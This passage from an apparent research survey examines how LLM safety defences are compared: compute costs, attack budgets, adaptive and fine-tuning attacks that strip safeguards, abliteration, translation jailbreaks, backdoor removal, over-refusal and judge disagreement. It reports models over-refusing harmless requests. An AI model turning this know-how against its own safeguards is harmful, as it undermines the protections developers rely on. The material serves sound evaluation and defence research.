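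Finally, the models reached different levels of safety. On the paper's small test, GCG, the attack R2D2 had trained on, succeeded on 5% of requests to the Zephyr model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAT, and on none to R2D2. PAIR, which neither model had trained on, succeeded on 10% of requests to the CAT model and 40% of those to R2D2. (A fuller table in the same paper gives R2D2's rate as 60%.) These results don't show how much compute each method needs to reach the same robustness.

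It is still true that attacks on embeddings take far less compute than attacks on text, with 20 passes instead of 2,570. CAT and CAPO use far less compute by every method of counting in the table. The total for a training run depends on how long somebody chose to train, as well as on the algorithm's compute per attack.

### Latent adversarial training in passes and in hours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2 more evenly. They used both methods to train the chat version of Llama 2 7B, combined each with the same kind of refusal fine-tuning, and ran each with three seeds. R2D2 required over 700 times as many passes as LAT, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

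The two figures differ by a factor of 20 probably because a GPU can test many of GCG's candidates at once. Five hundred passes in large batches take much less time than 500 passes one after another, and Sheshadri and colleagues state that their count ignores this. But counting passes can also understate how long R2D2 takes relative to another method. In Xhonneux and colleagues' timings, one R2D2 update has 276 times as many passes as a CAT update but takes 490 times as long. A ratio of passes is therefore not a reliable estimate of the ratio of hours, which requires timing both methods.

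The 36-fold figure is the better guide to what a developer would pay, though it's approximate. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and LAT on one, and every run took less than 12 hours. R2D2 therefore used under 96 GPU-hours, and dividing by 36 would put LAT below 2.7. The paper doesn't give the exact hours and describes the GPUs only as A100s or H100s. If the two methods ran on different types, part of the ratio would reflect the hardware.

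### When the budget sets the cost

He and colleagues published a table of FLOPs in July 2026 in which R2D2 again uses far more compute than its rivals. They studied classifiers, which are easier to score than chat models because an attack succeeds whenever it flips a correct label. Their method trains a small low-rank edit to the model's internal states at one layer, and computes its attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain blocks removed.

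The table below shows the compute used per training example on a film-review task, in trillions of FLOPs, with GCG's success rate in brackets. GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time against all three undefended classifiers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 3,750 (58%) | 331 (35%) | 162 (19%) |
| CAT | 185 (8%) | 76 (35%) | 32 (19%) |
| LAT | 167 (2%) | 66 (10%) | 29 (14%) |
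| Low-rank method | 140 (15%) | 39 (26%) | 20 (33%) |

Here R2D2 uses between 4 and 20 times as many FLOPs as CAT, not hundreds of times as many. In each round, this version of R2D2 attacks 200 examples with GCG, adds the successful attacks to a pool, and trains on the pool for 200 steps. He and colleagues ran five rounds on Llama, seven on Qwen and four on Pythia, choosing the number "based on the available compute budget". R2D2's total FLOP count therefore reflects the compute they had available, and they acknowledge that more rounds might have made the R2D2 models safer.

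Compute per training example is also a misleading measure for R2D2. Training used less than 3% of the method's total FLOPs, and the search for attacks used the rest. To get the per-example figure, He and colleagues divided that total by the number of training examples. If they had trained twice as long on the same attacks, the total would have risen by less than 3%, but the per-example figure would have fallen by almost half. On Llama, they halved the batch size to protect the classifier's accuracy. This spread each round's search over half as many examples, which by itself roughly doubled the published figure. Reporting the total compute for each finished model would avoid this problem.

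The comparison between LAT and the low-rank method is sounder, because both compute new attacks at every step. He and colleagues published their formulas, so readers can check where the savings come from. On Qwen, LAT attacks layer 8 of 36, while the low-rank method attacks layer 18 and so has a shorter backward pass, which stops at the attacked layer. By the formula, this difference accounts for about a quarter of the saving on Qwen. Ordinary LAT could also attack layer 18, though it might become less robust.

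For Llama, the published figure of 140 trillion matches the formula only if no neurons are removed from the copy used for attacks. Removing a quarter of them, as the paper describes, would give about 120 trillion. Either the researchers removed no neurons for that model, or the table understates how much the method saves. Readers couldn't find such a discrepancy if a paper reported only that its method was "30% cheaper".

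### Cost to target

Cost to target is the compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of safety and usefulness. The target, not the researchers, determines how long training lasts. A method that reaches the target early gets credit for stopping early, since only the compute used up to that point counts. A method that never reaches the target has no cost to target.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) applied this measure to another team's public data on adversarial training of Pythia spam classifiers in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale counted all the compute used for defence, including the search for attacks, until GCG's success rate fell to 10% or less. The rate had to stay there at the next checkpoint tested, and accuracy on unattacked messages had to remain within two points of its starting value. Canale registered these rules before looking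 at the outcomes.

Requiring a second checkpoint guards against a chance drop in the attack success rate, and the accuracy limit keeps a damaged classifier from qualifying. Chat models also need a limit on over-refusal, which Canale includes in a proposed protocol for future studies.

All 16 runs, two at each size, reached the target. The compute they needed grew roughly as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78). A classifier ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute to defend, although its original training had taken ten times as much. Defending a classifier took about 0.3% of its original training compute at the smallest size and 0.03% at the largest. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but each example took more compute.

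The original team had used fewer training rounds for larger models, from 60 for the smallest to 5 for the largest, which may have made the small models appear to need more compute. On the four smallest sizes, which shared the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval too wide to be informative (−0.37 to 0.87). These results cover one type of classifier and one attack, so they don't show how the compute needed to defend chat models grows.

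The same data include models trained against RandomToken, a weaker attack that tries random strings of tokens. None of their checkpoints reached the 10% target against GCG at any model size, and the lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. A table comparing compute use should list such a method as "not reached", along with the compute spent. Omitting this result, or reporting only the low compute per step, would make the method look more efficient than it is.

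In a second experiment, Canale used a similar rule to count the examples needed to remove a planted backdoor from Qwen 2.5 chat models. When the training included the backdoor's trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. The number of examples needed therefore depends on what the developer knows as well as on the training method, so two methods are comparable only if the developers using them know the same things.

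### A cheaper method for each target

Suppose that refusal fine-tuning and adversarial training both start from a model with an attack success rate of 60%, and that both keep the model useful throughout. In this invented comparison, compute is in arbitrary units and includes the search for attacks.

| Compute spent | Refusal fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 55% |
| 2 | 19% | 49% |
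| 5 | 15% | 36% |
| 10 | 13% | 23% |
| 20 | 12% | 9% |
| 40 | 10% | 4% |
| 80 | 10% | 4% |

For a target of 20%, refusal fine-tuning needs 2 units and adversarial training needs 20. For a target of 10%, refusal fine-tuning needs 40 units and adversarial training still needs 20. Only adversarial training reaches 5%, and it needs 40 units. Someone who chose the target after seeing these numbers could truthfully claim in an abstract that either method is more efficient.

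Researchers can avoid this by fixing two or three targets in advance, or by publishing the whole table. The targets should include one that the older method reaches comfortably and one that would matter to a developer. Researchers must test both methods against the same strong attack, because a weak one would let either method reach the target too soon.

Measuring every point from a single long run can be unfair, because a checkpoint taken before the learning rate has fallen may be worse than the model from a finished run of the same length. In the spam data, the attacks used in training also grew stronger from round to round, so an early checkpoint had been trained only against weak ones. Canale's own experiments on Qwen models kept the learning rate constant, which removes the first problem. Otherwise, researchers can train a few separate runs of different planned lengths. They can use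 a quick attack to find roughly where each method reaches the target, and run the compute-intensive attack only on the models near that point.

The choice of task can also reverse a ranking of methods. On the film-review task with Pythia 1.4B, LAT resisted GCG slightly better than R2D2 and used less than a fifth of the FLOPs per example. On a short password-checking task, He and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 88% of the time against LAT, 52% against their low-rank method and 4% against R2D2. A developer who needed to keep that rate below 10% would have had to choose R2D2, which used the most compute of the three.

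## Giving every defence an equally strong attacker

Most attacks succeed more often when the attacker has a larger budget. An attack success rate therefore applies to only one budget, and a defence that looks strong at that budget may fail at a larger one. To compare two defences, researchers need to plot the attack success rate for each across all the budgets a realistic attacker might have.

### How the budget can reverse a ranking

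Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured such curves for text classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, whether or not the classifier had gone through adversarial training. To describe the trends, they fitted straight lines to the log odds of success against the log of compute, which amounts to the formula

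p / (1 − p) = cκ^a

where p is the attack success rate and κ is the attacker's compute. The constant c gives the odds of success with one unit of compute, and a determines how quickly more compute raises them.

FERN, the invented method with an attack success rate of 9% against 24% for adversarial training, could have a curve of this kind. Suppose that c is 0.02 and a is 0.7 for FERN, and that both constants are 0.2 for adversarial training. With compute in arbitrary units, the attack success rates would be:

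| Attack compute | FERN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 17% |
| 10 | 9% | 24% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 56% |

FERN's abstract reports the result for 10 units. An attacker with 100 units does equally well against both defences, and one with 1,000 units does much better against FERN. The ranking also reverses when the defences are compared at a fixed success rate instead of a fixed budget. To succeed on 20% of requests, the attacker needs 37 units against FERN and 3 against adversarial training. To succeed on half, the attacker needs about 270 units against FERN and 3,100 against adversarial training.

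Unequal attack budgets distort the comparison further. If FERN's developers attacked their own model with 10 units and copied the rate for adversarial training from an older paper that had spent 1,000, they would report attack success rates of 9% for FERN and 44% for adversarial training. When both are attacked with 1,000 units, FERN's rate is 28 points higher, making it the weaker defence.

Drawing the curve takes little extra compute. A long attack also covers every shorter budget, so researchers only have to record how much of the budget the attack had used when each request first produced a harmful answer.

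### Matching budgets and code

Beyer and colleagues report that most papers give results at a single compute budget, usually the one that produces the highest success rate possible with the compute the researchers have. That budget often comes from default settings. By their count, GCG's defaults allow 256,000 forward and 500 backward passes for each request, while PAIR takes up to about 60,000 forward passes. This makes GCG look inefficient, although it reaches substantial success rates in far fewer steps than its defaults allow. They recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate. A comparison that fixes neither is informative only if one method does better on every measure.

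The right unit for the budget depends on the attacker. Somebody who has downloaded a model's weights can run it as often as their hardware allows, so compute is the natural limit. Somebody attacking a hosted chatbot may run out of queries first, because the provider can notice and block many similar requests. Which of two defences is better could therefore depend on which of these attackers they face.

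The number of answers an attacker may inspect is also part of the budget. Some attacks check an answer at every step and count any harmful one as a success, while others prepare a single prompt and test it once. Beyer and colleagues argue that papers must keep these two kinds of result separate, since each extra answer gives the attacker another chance to succeed and the judge another chance to make a mistake.

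Two attackers with equal budgets can still differ in strength if their code differs. In the GCG test on Llama 3.1 8B that gave success rates from 71% to 85%, Beyer and colleagues changed one detail of a reference set-up at a time, each time running 250 steps on the same 100 requests. Leaving out the system prompt had the largest effect:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's message format, a system prompt, a strict filter on the attack's text, 16-bit weights | 77% |
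| Message format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from a widely used version of GCG | 78% |
| Wider range of characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With only 100 requests, differences of a few points may be luck, but a fall from 77% to 47% is not. Researchers who tested their own defence without a system prompt and the baseline with one could report a 30-point improvement from a method that does nothing.

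Using the same code for both defences prevents most, but not all, of these errors. Llama 2 puts an invisible token at the start of its answers. GCG succeeded on 63% of requests after 250 steps when Beyer and colleagues' attack code didn't account for that token, and on 91% when it did. The same oversight would do no harm on a model that doesn't produce the token, so a shared bug can weaken the attack on only one of two defences if they start from different models. Beyer and colleagues advise researchers to check by hand, token by token, that the attack lines up with what the model produces.

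### The compute needed to reach 50% risk

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attack-budget curve to a single number, compute to 50% risk. For each model and attack, it recorded R(λ), the share of requests the attack had broken within λ queries, and C(λ), the average compute used per request by then. The attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so easy requests use little compute. Compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) is at least 0.5, or infinity if the attack never breaks half the requests.

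They tested ten models with GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, an attack that uses ready-made templates. Each attack could make at most ten queries per request, and they repeated every experiment with ten seeds. The compute total covers the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

Four of the models were successive stages of Tulu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers started from the base model, fine-tuned it on example conversations, applied the preference-training method DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The table gives compute to 50% risk on HarmBench requests in teraFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

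| Model after | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

Tulu 3 was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, and both later training stages made it easier to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few adversarial prompts and that the final stage rewarded correct answers but not refusals. A new safety method applied to the finished model could therefore double the compute an attacker needs and still leave the model easier to break than it was after supervised fine-tuning. Testing that earlier checkpoint as well would reveal this.

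"Not reached" means only that the attack did not break half the requests within a small budget. GCG ran for ten steps with 128 candidates in each, or 1,280 in total, about half a percent of the 256,000 it tries by default. The 50% threshold also means that a small difference can change what the table reports. JailBroken broke almost exactly half the requests after supervised fine-tuning, and at 49% the table would have shown no number. For these four models, the plain success rate after ten queries gives nearly the same ranking, so the new measure mainly adds a sense of scale.

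The comparison of Qwen3 4B with SafeRL, a version that went through extra safety training, depended on the attack and the attacker's compute. Against JailBroken, the two were close, with attack success rates of 86% for the original and 83% for SafeRL. Against PAIR, the rates after ten queries were 98% and 75%, but an attacker with very little compute did better against SafeRL. Against GCG, SafeRL was worse at every compute budget, with 67% of requests broken compared with 36% for the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because SafeRL's safety training used prompts in natural language, unlike GCG's. A paper could therefore present the extra training as a clear success, a marginal one or a failure by choosing one attack and one compute budget.

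Averages over requests also hide differences between kinds of harm. The compute JailBroken needed to reach 50% risk against SafeRL varied about fivefold, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG prompts on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and used them on Qwen3 8B, success rose quickly, then levelled off at 15%. A single success rate would not show whether the attack had levelled off or would keep improving with more compute.

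The paper's conclusion that model size offers little protection against JailBroken depends partly on how it counts compute. Between the Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for JailBroken, from 8.2 to 22.8 teraFLOPs. The judge has 8 billion parameters whichever model is under attack. By the paper's formula, a 250-token answer from the smallest model takes only 0.25 teraFLOPs, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2. An attacker who read the answers instead of running a judge would not use that compute, and would see a much larger increase between the two models. The success rates do support the conclusion, since JailBroken's rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

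None of the three attacks was adaptive. Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that adaptive ones would make the models look less robust.

### Attack compute against defence compute

A developer who can spend more on safety training wants to know how much harder that makes the attacker's job. Howe and colleagues measured this for Pythia spam classifiers trained against GCG. For each amount of adversarial training, they estimated the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. If A is the attacker's compute and D the defender's, a straight line on a log-log plot means

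A ∝ D^s

At every model size studied, the slope s was below 1. If s were 0.5, doubling the adversarial training would raise the compute an attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would have more than they needed. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the test attack differed from the one used in training.

Larger models shifted the curves in the defender's favour, so defence compute equal to a given share of the original training compute gave more protection. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model might eventually take more compute than defending it. That extrapolates from classifiers of up to 12 billion parameters. It also compares the compute for attacking one message with the compute for adversarial training, which is done once and protects against every message, so the slope of the curves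 is easier to interpret than their level.

Howe and colleagues also measured the slope for only one training method, which used GCG to find training examples. They note that attacks on a model's internal states, as in LAT, take less compute and might shift the advantage towards the defender. Running the same experiment with two safety training methods would show which adds more protection for each extra unit of compute.

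### Training against the test attack

An attack that a defence has trained on is a poor test of it. R2D2, for example, was much more robust to GCG, which it trained on, than to PAIR. Beyer and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each attack relies on the sample answers supplied by the benchmark. Many automated attacks use these answers to measure their progress, and R2D2 resists such attacks fairly well, including ones it never trained on. PAIR relies on the sample answers much less.

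Other defences may benefit in the same way without using any attack in training. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request to write a blog post and measured the probability each assigned to a reply in the benchmark's usual style. It was extremely low for released models trained with circuit breakers, CAT and LAT, probably because their training data contained similar replies as examples of what to avoid. An attack that aims for such a reply will work poorly against these models even if they would give the same harmful content in other words. Because the test used a single request, it shows that the problem exists but not how much it distorts published scores.

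Robustness carries over between attacks to some extent. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained against GCG also resisted a weaker attack called BEAST. Training against a weaker attack helped much less against a stronger one. As in the data that Canale analysed, training against random strings gave classifiers only limited protection against GCG, and large ones gained less than small ones. Large classifiers trained against GCG also resisted a slightly altered version of it, but no size of classifier reliably resisted a more heavily altered one.

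The comparison should therefore include attacks that neither defence trained on, with the results for familiar attacks listed separately. At each budget, the figure to compare is the highest success rate that any attack achieves:

S(b) = max S_i(b)

where S_i(b) is the success rate of attack i with budget b. Some papers, including *MixAT*, instead count a request as broken if at least one attack in a suite succeeds. That is a sensible measure of safety, but an attacker who tries five attacks on every request must pay for all five, so the budget is their sum.

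Even the best of several standard attacks may be much weaker than an attack designed for that specific defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) tested two circuit breaker models against attackers who have the model's weights, and raised the success rate of one kind of attack from the reported 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%.

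Adaptive attacks make it harder to treat defences equally, because much of their strength comes from human ingenuity, which FLOPs don't measure. If a team spends a month attacking the baseline and an afternoon attacking its own method, equal compute will not make the comparison fair. Researchers can at least spend the same number of working days attacking each defence, give each attack the same tuning budget, and report both.

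### When the attacker can retrain the model

For defences meant to survive later fine-tuning, the attacker's budget is mainly the length of training. The attacker also chooses the training settings and can start again if a run fails. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how much these choices matter by re-testing the released models of two such defences, RepNoise and TAR.

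RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the examples, which was fixed in the original code. They shuffled the examples with five different seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2 after the same attack.

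TAR was supposed to keep a model from relearning hazardous biology. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. Its developers had reported that two of their fine-tuning attacks left the score at about that level and a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the original model. The published results lay within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported them correctly, but they had seen only one draw from a very wide distribution.

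An attacker needs only one successful run. If a single run succeeds with probability q, at least one of k runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

An attack that works one time in five gives someone who makes five attempts a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers comparing two defences should rerun the attack the same number of times on each and report the worst outcome for the defender alongside the average.

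Ordinary changes of settings had similar effects. Both defences failed more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used public version. A different learning-rate schedule made one erratic attack on TAR reliable. The loss during the failed attacks jumped suddenly in the first few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, which a careful attacker can avoid.

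Averaging over attacks can also hide a failure. TAR's main table averages over 28 attackers, of which 20 use the same dataset with different settings. Only two use LoRA, which largely broke the defence in the developers' own results. If 26 attackers left the score at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%, which looks like near-perfect protection even though anyone who wanted the hazardous knowledge would use LoRA.

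Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, kept the attack fixed and varied only how long it ran. They surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each one relies on a limited picture of the attacker. TAR and several others minimize a loss of the form

L(θ) + λR(θ′)

where L(θ) keeps the released weights θ safe and useful, θ′ is the weights after a short simulated attack, and R penalizes the model if the simulated attack has worked. The constant λ sets the weight of that penalty. Nothing in the formula controls what happens when a real attacker trains beyond θ′. Other defences protect the model only within a set distance of its original state, or try to tie harmful ability to useful ability so that an attacker who restores the first damages the second.

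To test this, they applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, once at each of three learning rates. They did these 72 runs and matching runs on the undefended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and capability as the average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

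All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaging 0.372. An increase of 0.022 is hardly a failure, so the comparison with the undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so the defences did little to delay it.

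The results varied, however. The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine gave the attacker a model that was both more harmful and more capable. The attack on VAA with Qwen3 produced a model of little use, since it did about as well as guessing on four-option questions. VAA with Zephyr is the real exception, because harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But the defended model started with a capability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr, so the defence had already removed much of the capability an attacker would want.

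Each run used one seed, and Qi and colleagues' results suggest that some would have ended differently with another. The attacks also stopped after three passes, and VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer one. The early points on these curves may make the defences look stronger than they are, because an attacker who planned a short run could probably do more damage in the same number of steps. As with training compute, separate runs of different planned lengths would give a more accurate curve.

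Zloczower and colleagues mention a useful check from earlier work on image classifiers, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack was too short to support a claim that the defence holds.

### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

A defence that every determined attacker can eventually break may still make attacks take more time or resources. Ehghaghi and colleagues think developers should aim for this, so that attacks take more effort than they are worth. They compare this goal to the "work factor" in computer security, the effort needed to break a system. Nasr and colleagues set a much higher standard. They think a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in a day doesn't offer real security, unlike encryption, which nobody has enough computing power to break.

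The attacks so far are cheap. The highest compute to 50% risk in the Tulu 3 table is 521 teraFLOPs per request. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about five seconds, which costs a third of a cent at $2 an hour. The full fine-tuning attack in *A Few Steps Further* takes at most 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on an 8-billion-parameter model, by the usual estimate for LoRA, or about 75 minutes and $2.50 on the same GPU. A defence that made the attacker train a hundred times as long would raise the cost to $250, which might deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

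How much a harder attack deters attackers also depends on how often they must repeat it. With downloadable weights, one person can remove the safeguards and share the harmful model, so nobody else has to repeat the work. With a hosted chatbot, the attacker may have to repeat the attack for each new request, and the provider has time to notice and respond. A tenfold increase in the effort required therefore deters attackers more on a hosted model than on a downloadable one. In both cases, attackers have no reason to put in more effort than they would need to use another model of similar ability with weaker safeguards.

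Qi and colleagues point out that a safeguard that fails against a determined adversary may still stop ordinary users from accidentally removing a model's refusals when they fine-tune it on harmless data. They accept that some defences may make attacks harder on average without improving security in the worst case, and they ask developers to say which benefit they are claiming.

They suggest the ratings of burglar-resistant safes as a model. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A safety paper could similarly state which attacks its defence withstood, how many times the researchers ran each one, and for how many GPU-hours. On Llama 3.1 8B, the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested would be rated at 75 minutes at most.

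## Measuring harm and helpfulness on the same terms

A model that refuses every request is useless, but its attack success rate is zero however large the attack budget, so no safety method can beat it on harm. Real comparisons can include models that refuse nearly everything.

Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences, including their own, INSEP, against abliteration, an attack that finds the direction in a model's internal states associated with refusal and edits the weights to remove it. On Llama 3.2 1B, the model defended with latent adversarial training (LAT) had a harm score of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the strongest such attack, compared with 0.832 for the undefended model. LAT was easily the best of the seven defences on harm alone, but the attacked LAT model also refused every harmless prompt, an over-refusal rate of 1.000.

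This LAT model is flawed because it refused 87% of harmless prompts before anyone attacked it. Refusing everything after an attack isn't a fault in itself, and a defence that made the model useless to the attacker but kept it good for everyone else would be excellent. The table shows harm averaged over five attacks, and the other measures from before the attacks. An answer is direct if it makes a real attempt at the question.

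| Llama 3.2 1B with | Harm | Over-refusal | Direct answers | MMLU | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.60 | 6% | 99% | 46.7% | 0.38 |
| LAT | 0.003 | 87% | 27% | 30.9% | 0.06 |
| ART | 0.04 | 17% | 67% | 43.7% | 0.60 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.15 | 9% | 92% | 46.5% | 0.74 |
| INSEP | 0.09 | 9% | 98% | 48.6% | 0.83 |

This result reflects a few bad training runs more than LAT in general. Brugere and colleagues used each defence's default settings and left LAT out of their later tuning search because they had problems training with it. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 8% of harmless prompts when trained with LAT, compared with 5% for the undefended model.

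The composite score in the last column is

(1 − H) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, M/M₀)

where H is the average harm, coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and M and M₀ are the MMLU scores of the defended and undefended models. Taking the minimum stops a model from making up for constant refusals with fluent prose. But any single score has to set an exchange rate between harm and usefulness. Under this one, a model that complies with half of all harmful requests and answers every harmless one scores 0.5. So does a model that refuses every harmful request and half of the harmless ones. Few developers would be indifferent between the two.

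### Matching over-refusal

When two methods refuse harmless prompts equally often, we can compare them without weighing harm against refusals. In the table, circuit breakers and INSEP both refuse 9% of harmless prompts, so their harm scores of 0.15 and 0.09 are directly comparable, at least at default settings.

Two methods usually refuse harmless prompts at different rates, so researchers have to train several versions of each, with more or less weight on safety, and measure attack success and over-refusal for every version. They can then compare the versions that refuse, say, 5% of harmless prompts, or plot all of them and see whether one method's curve lies below the other's throughout. The tuning search already produces most of these versions.

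Xhonneux and colleagues drew a curve of this kind for CAPO, their preference-training variant of continuous adversarial training (CAT). They trained seven versions of Gemma 2B, varying the strength of the training attack and a setting in the loss function. The results ranged from very robust models with no usefulness to less robust models that were slightly more useful than the original. But the axes were MMLU and the loss under the text attack GCG, so the curve doesn't measure refusals.

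A plot of attack success against over-refusal should also include a trivial baseline: refusing at random. Suppose the undefended model has an attack success rate of a and an over-refusal rate of o. A filter that blocks a random share r of all requests, harmful or not, gives

attack success = a(1 − r), over-refusal = o + r(1 − o)

If a is 60%, o is 4% and the filter blocks half of all requests, attack success falls to 30% and over-refusal rises to 52%. (The filter must treat the same request the same way every time, or an attacker could get past it by repeating the request.) Varying r traces a straight line from the undefended model to a model that refuses everything. A defence on this line does no better than a filter that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

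General knowledge tests are a poor substitute for measuring over-refusal. When Brugere and colleagues removed the part of INSEP's training that preserves ordinary answers, average harm on Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.056 to 0.031, but over-refusal rose from 7% to 29% and about 41% of answers became incoherent. If MMLU had been the only measure of usefulness, this version would still have ranked fourth of the eight they compared. The claim of "no loss of helpfulness" in FERN's abstract could easily rest on a test like MMLU.

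The choice of harmless prompts also matters. XSTest has 250 that sound alarming but are plainly innocent, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. OR-Bench is larger, but a language model wrote its prompts and some are ambiguous. For example, one is a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Beyer and colleagues object that many such prompts look like common jailbreaks, so a model that refuses them may be doing what its developer wanted. They recommend extending XSTest or using 1,306 similar prompts from a dataset called CoCoNot. A small group can use a large set because each prompt needs only one answer, so measuring over-refusal takes little compute.

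### The same chat format for both tests

Chat models use a template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's message starts and ends. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that researchers usually tested safety with the template but tested usefulness, on benchmarks such as MMLU, without it. A model can behave very differently in the two conditions, and real users' harmless questions come with the template too. A model might refuse nearly everything in a chat and still do well on multiple-choice questions asked without the template.

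Without the chat template, the adversarially trained model R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3% of Zephyr, an ordinary chat model of the same size. Xhonneux and colleagues then wrote 40 harmless requests, such as how to bake a chocolate cake, and sent them to both models with the template. Zephyr answered all 40, but R2D2 answered only 17.

R2D2 seems to have over-refused because its training data consisted largely of blunt commands. It refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but answered both when they began with "Could you please". Because it had partly learned to refuse blunt phrasing, testing it with polite harmless prompts would have missed the over-refusal, and testing it with blunt harmful prompts would have made it look safer than it was.

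The new test also exposed a weakness in CAT, the method its inventors were proposing. The undefended Phi-3 model answered 39 of the 40 requests, but after CAT it answered only 26. CAT did much better on Zephyr, which still answered nearly all of them. On 5,700 MMLU questions sent with the template, however, the gap between the methods was small. R2D2 refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, while Zephyr itself refused none. R2D2's over-refusal rate was 58% on one set and 5% on the other, so this measure can't be compared between papers that use different harmless prompts, even if both use the template.

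### How much depends on the judge

Harm is harder to score than refusal. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier (built on Llama 2 13B) and StrongREJECT's (built on Gemma 2B), on the same 5,269,564 answers from 10 attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower attack success rates, as its stricter definition of harm would suggest.

The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so it could change rankings. It differed considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, and safety training methods are often compared on such closely related models. Without human labels, the experiment can't show which judge was wrong, only that at least one was.

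In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the company's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests. By Beyer and colleagues' reading of the published chart, the automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%. The automated judge underestimated how often both models responded safely, but the error was much larger for Claude, and that difference accounted for most of o1's lead.

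Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a more extreme disagreement between scoring methods. They ran eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results by keyword matching for refusal phrases, with a fine-tuned classifier, and with the language model Qwen3 30B following StrongREJECT's written instructions. One attack translates each request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. It succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by Qwen3. It ranked first among the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third.

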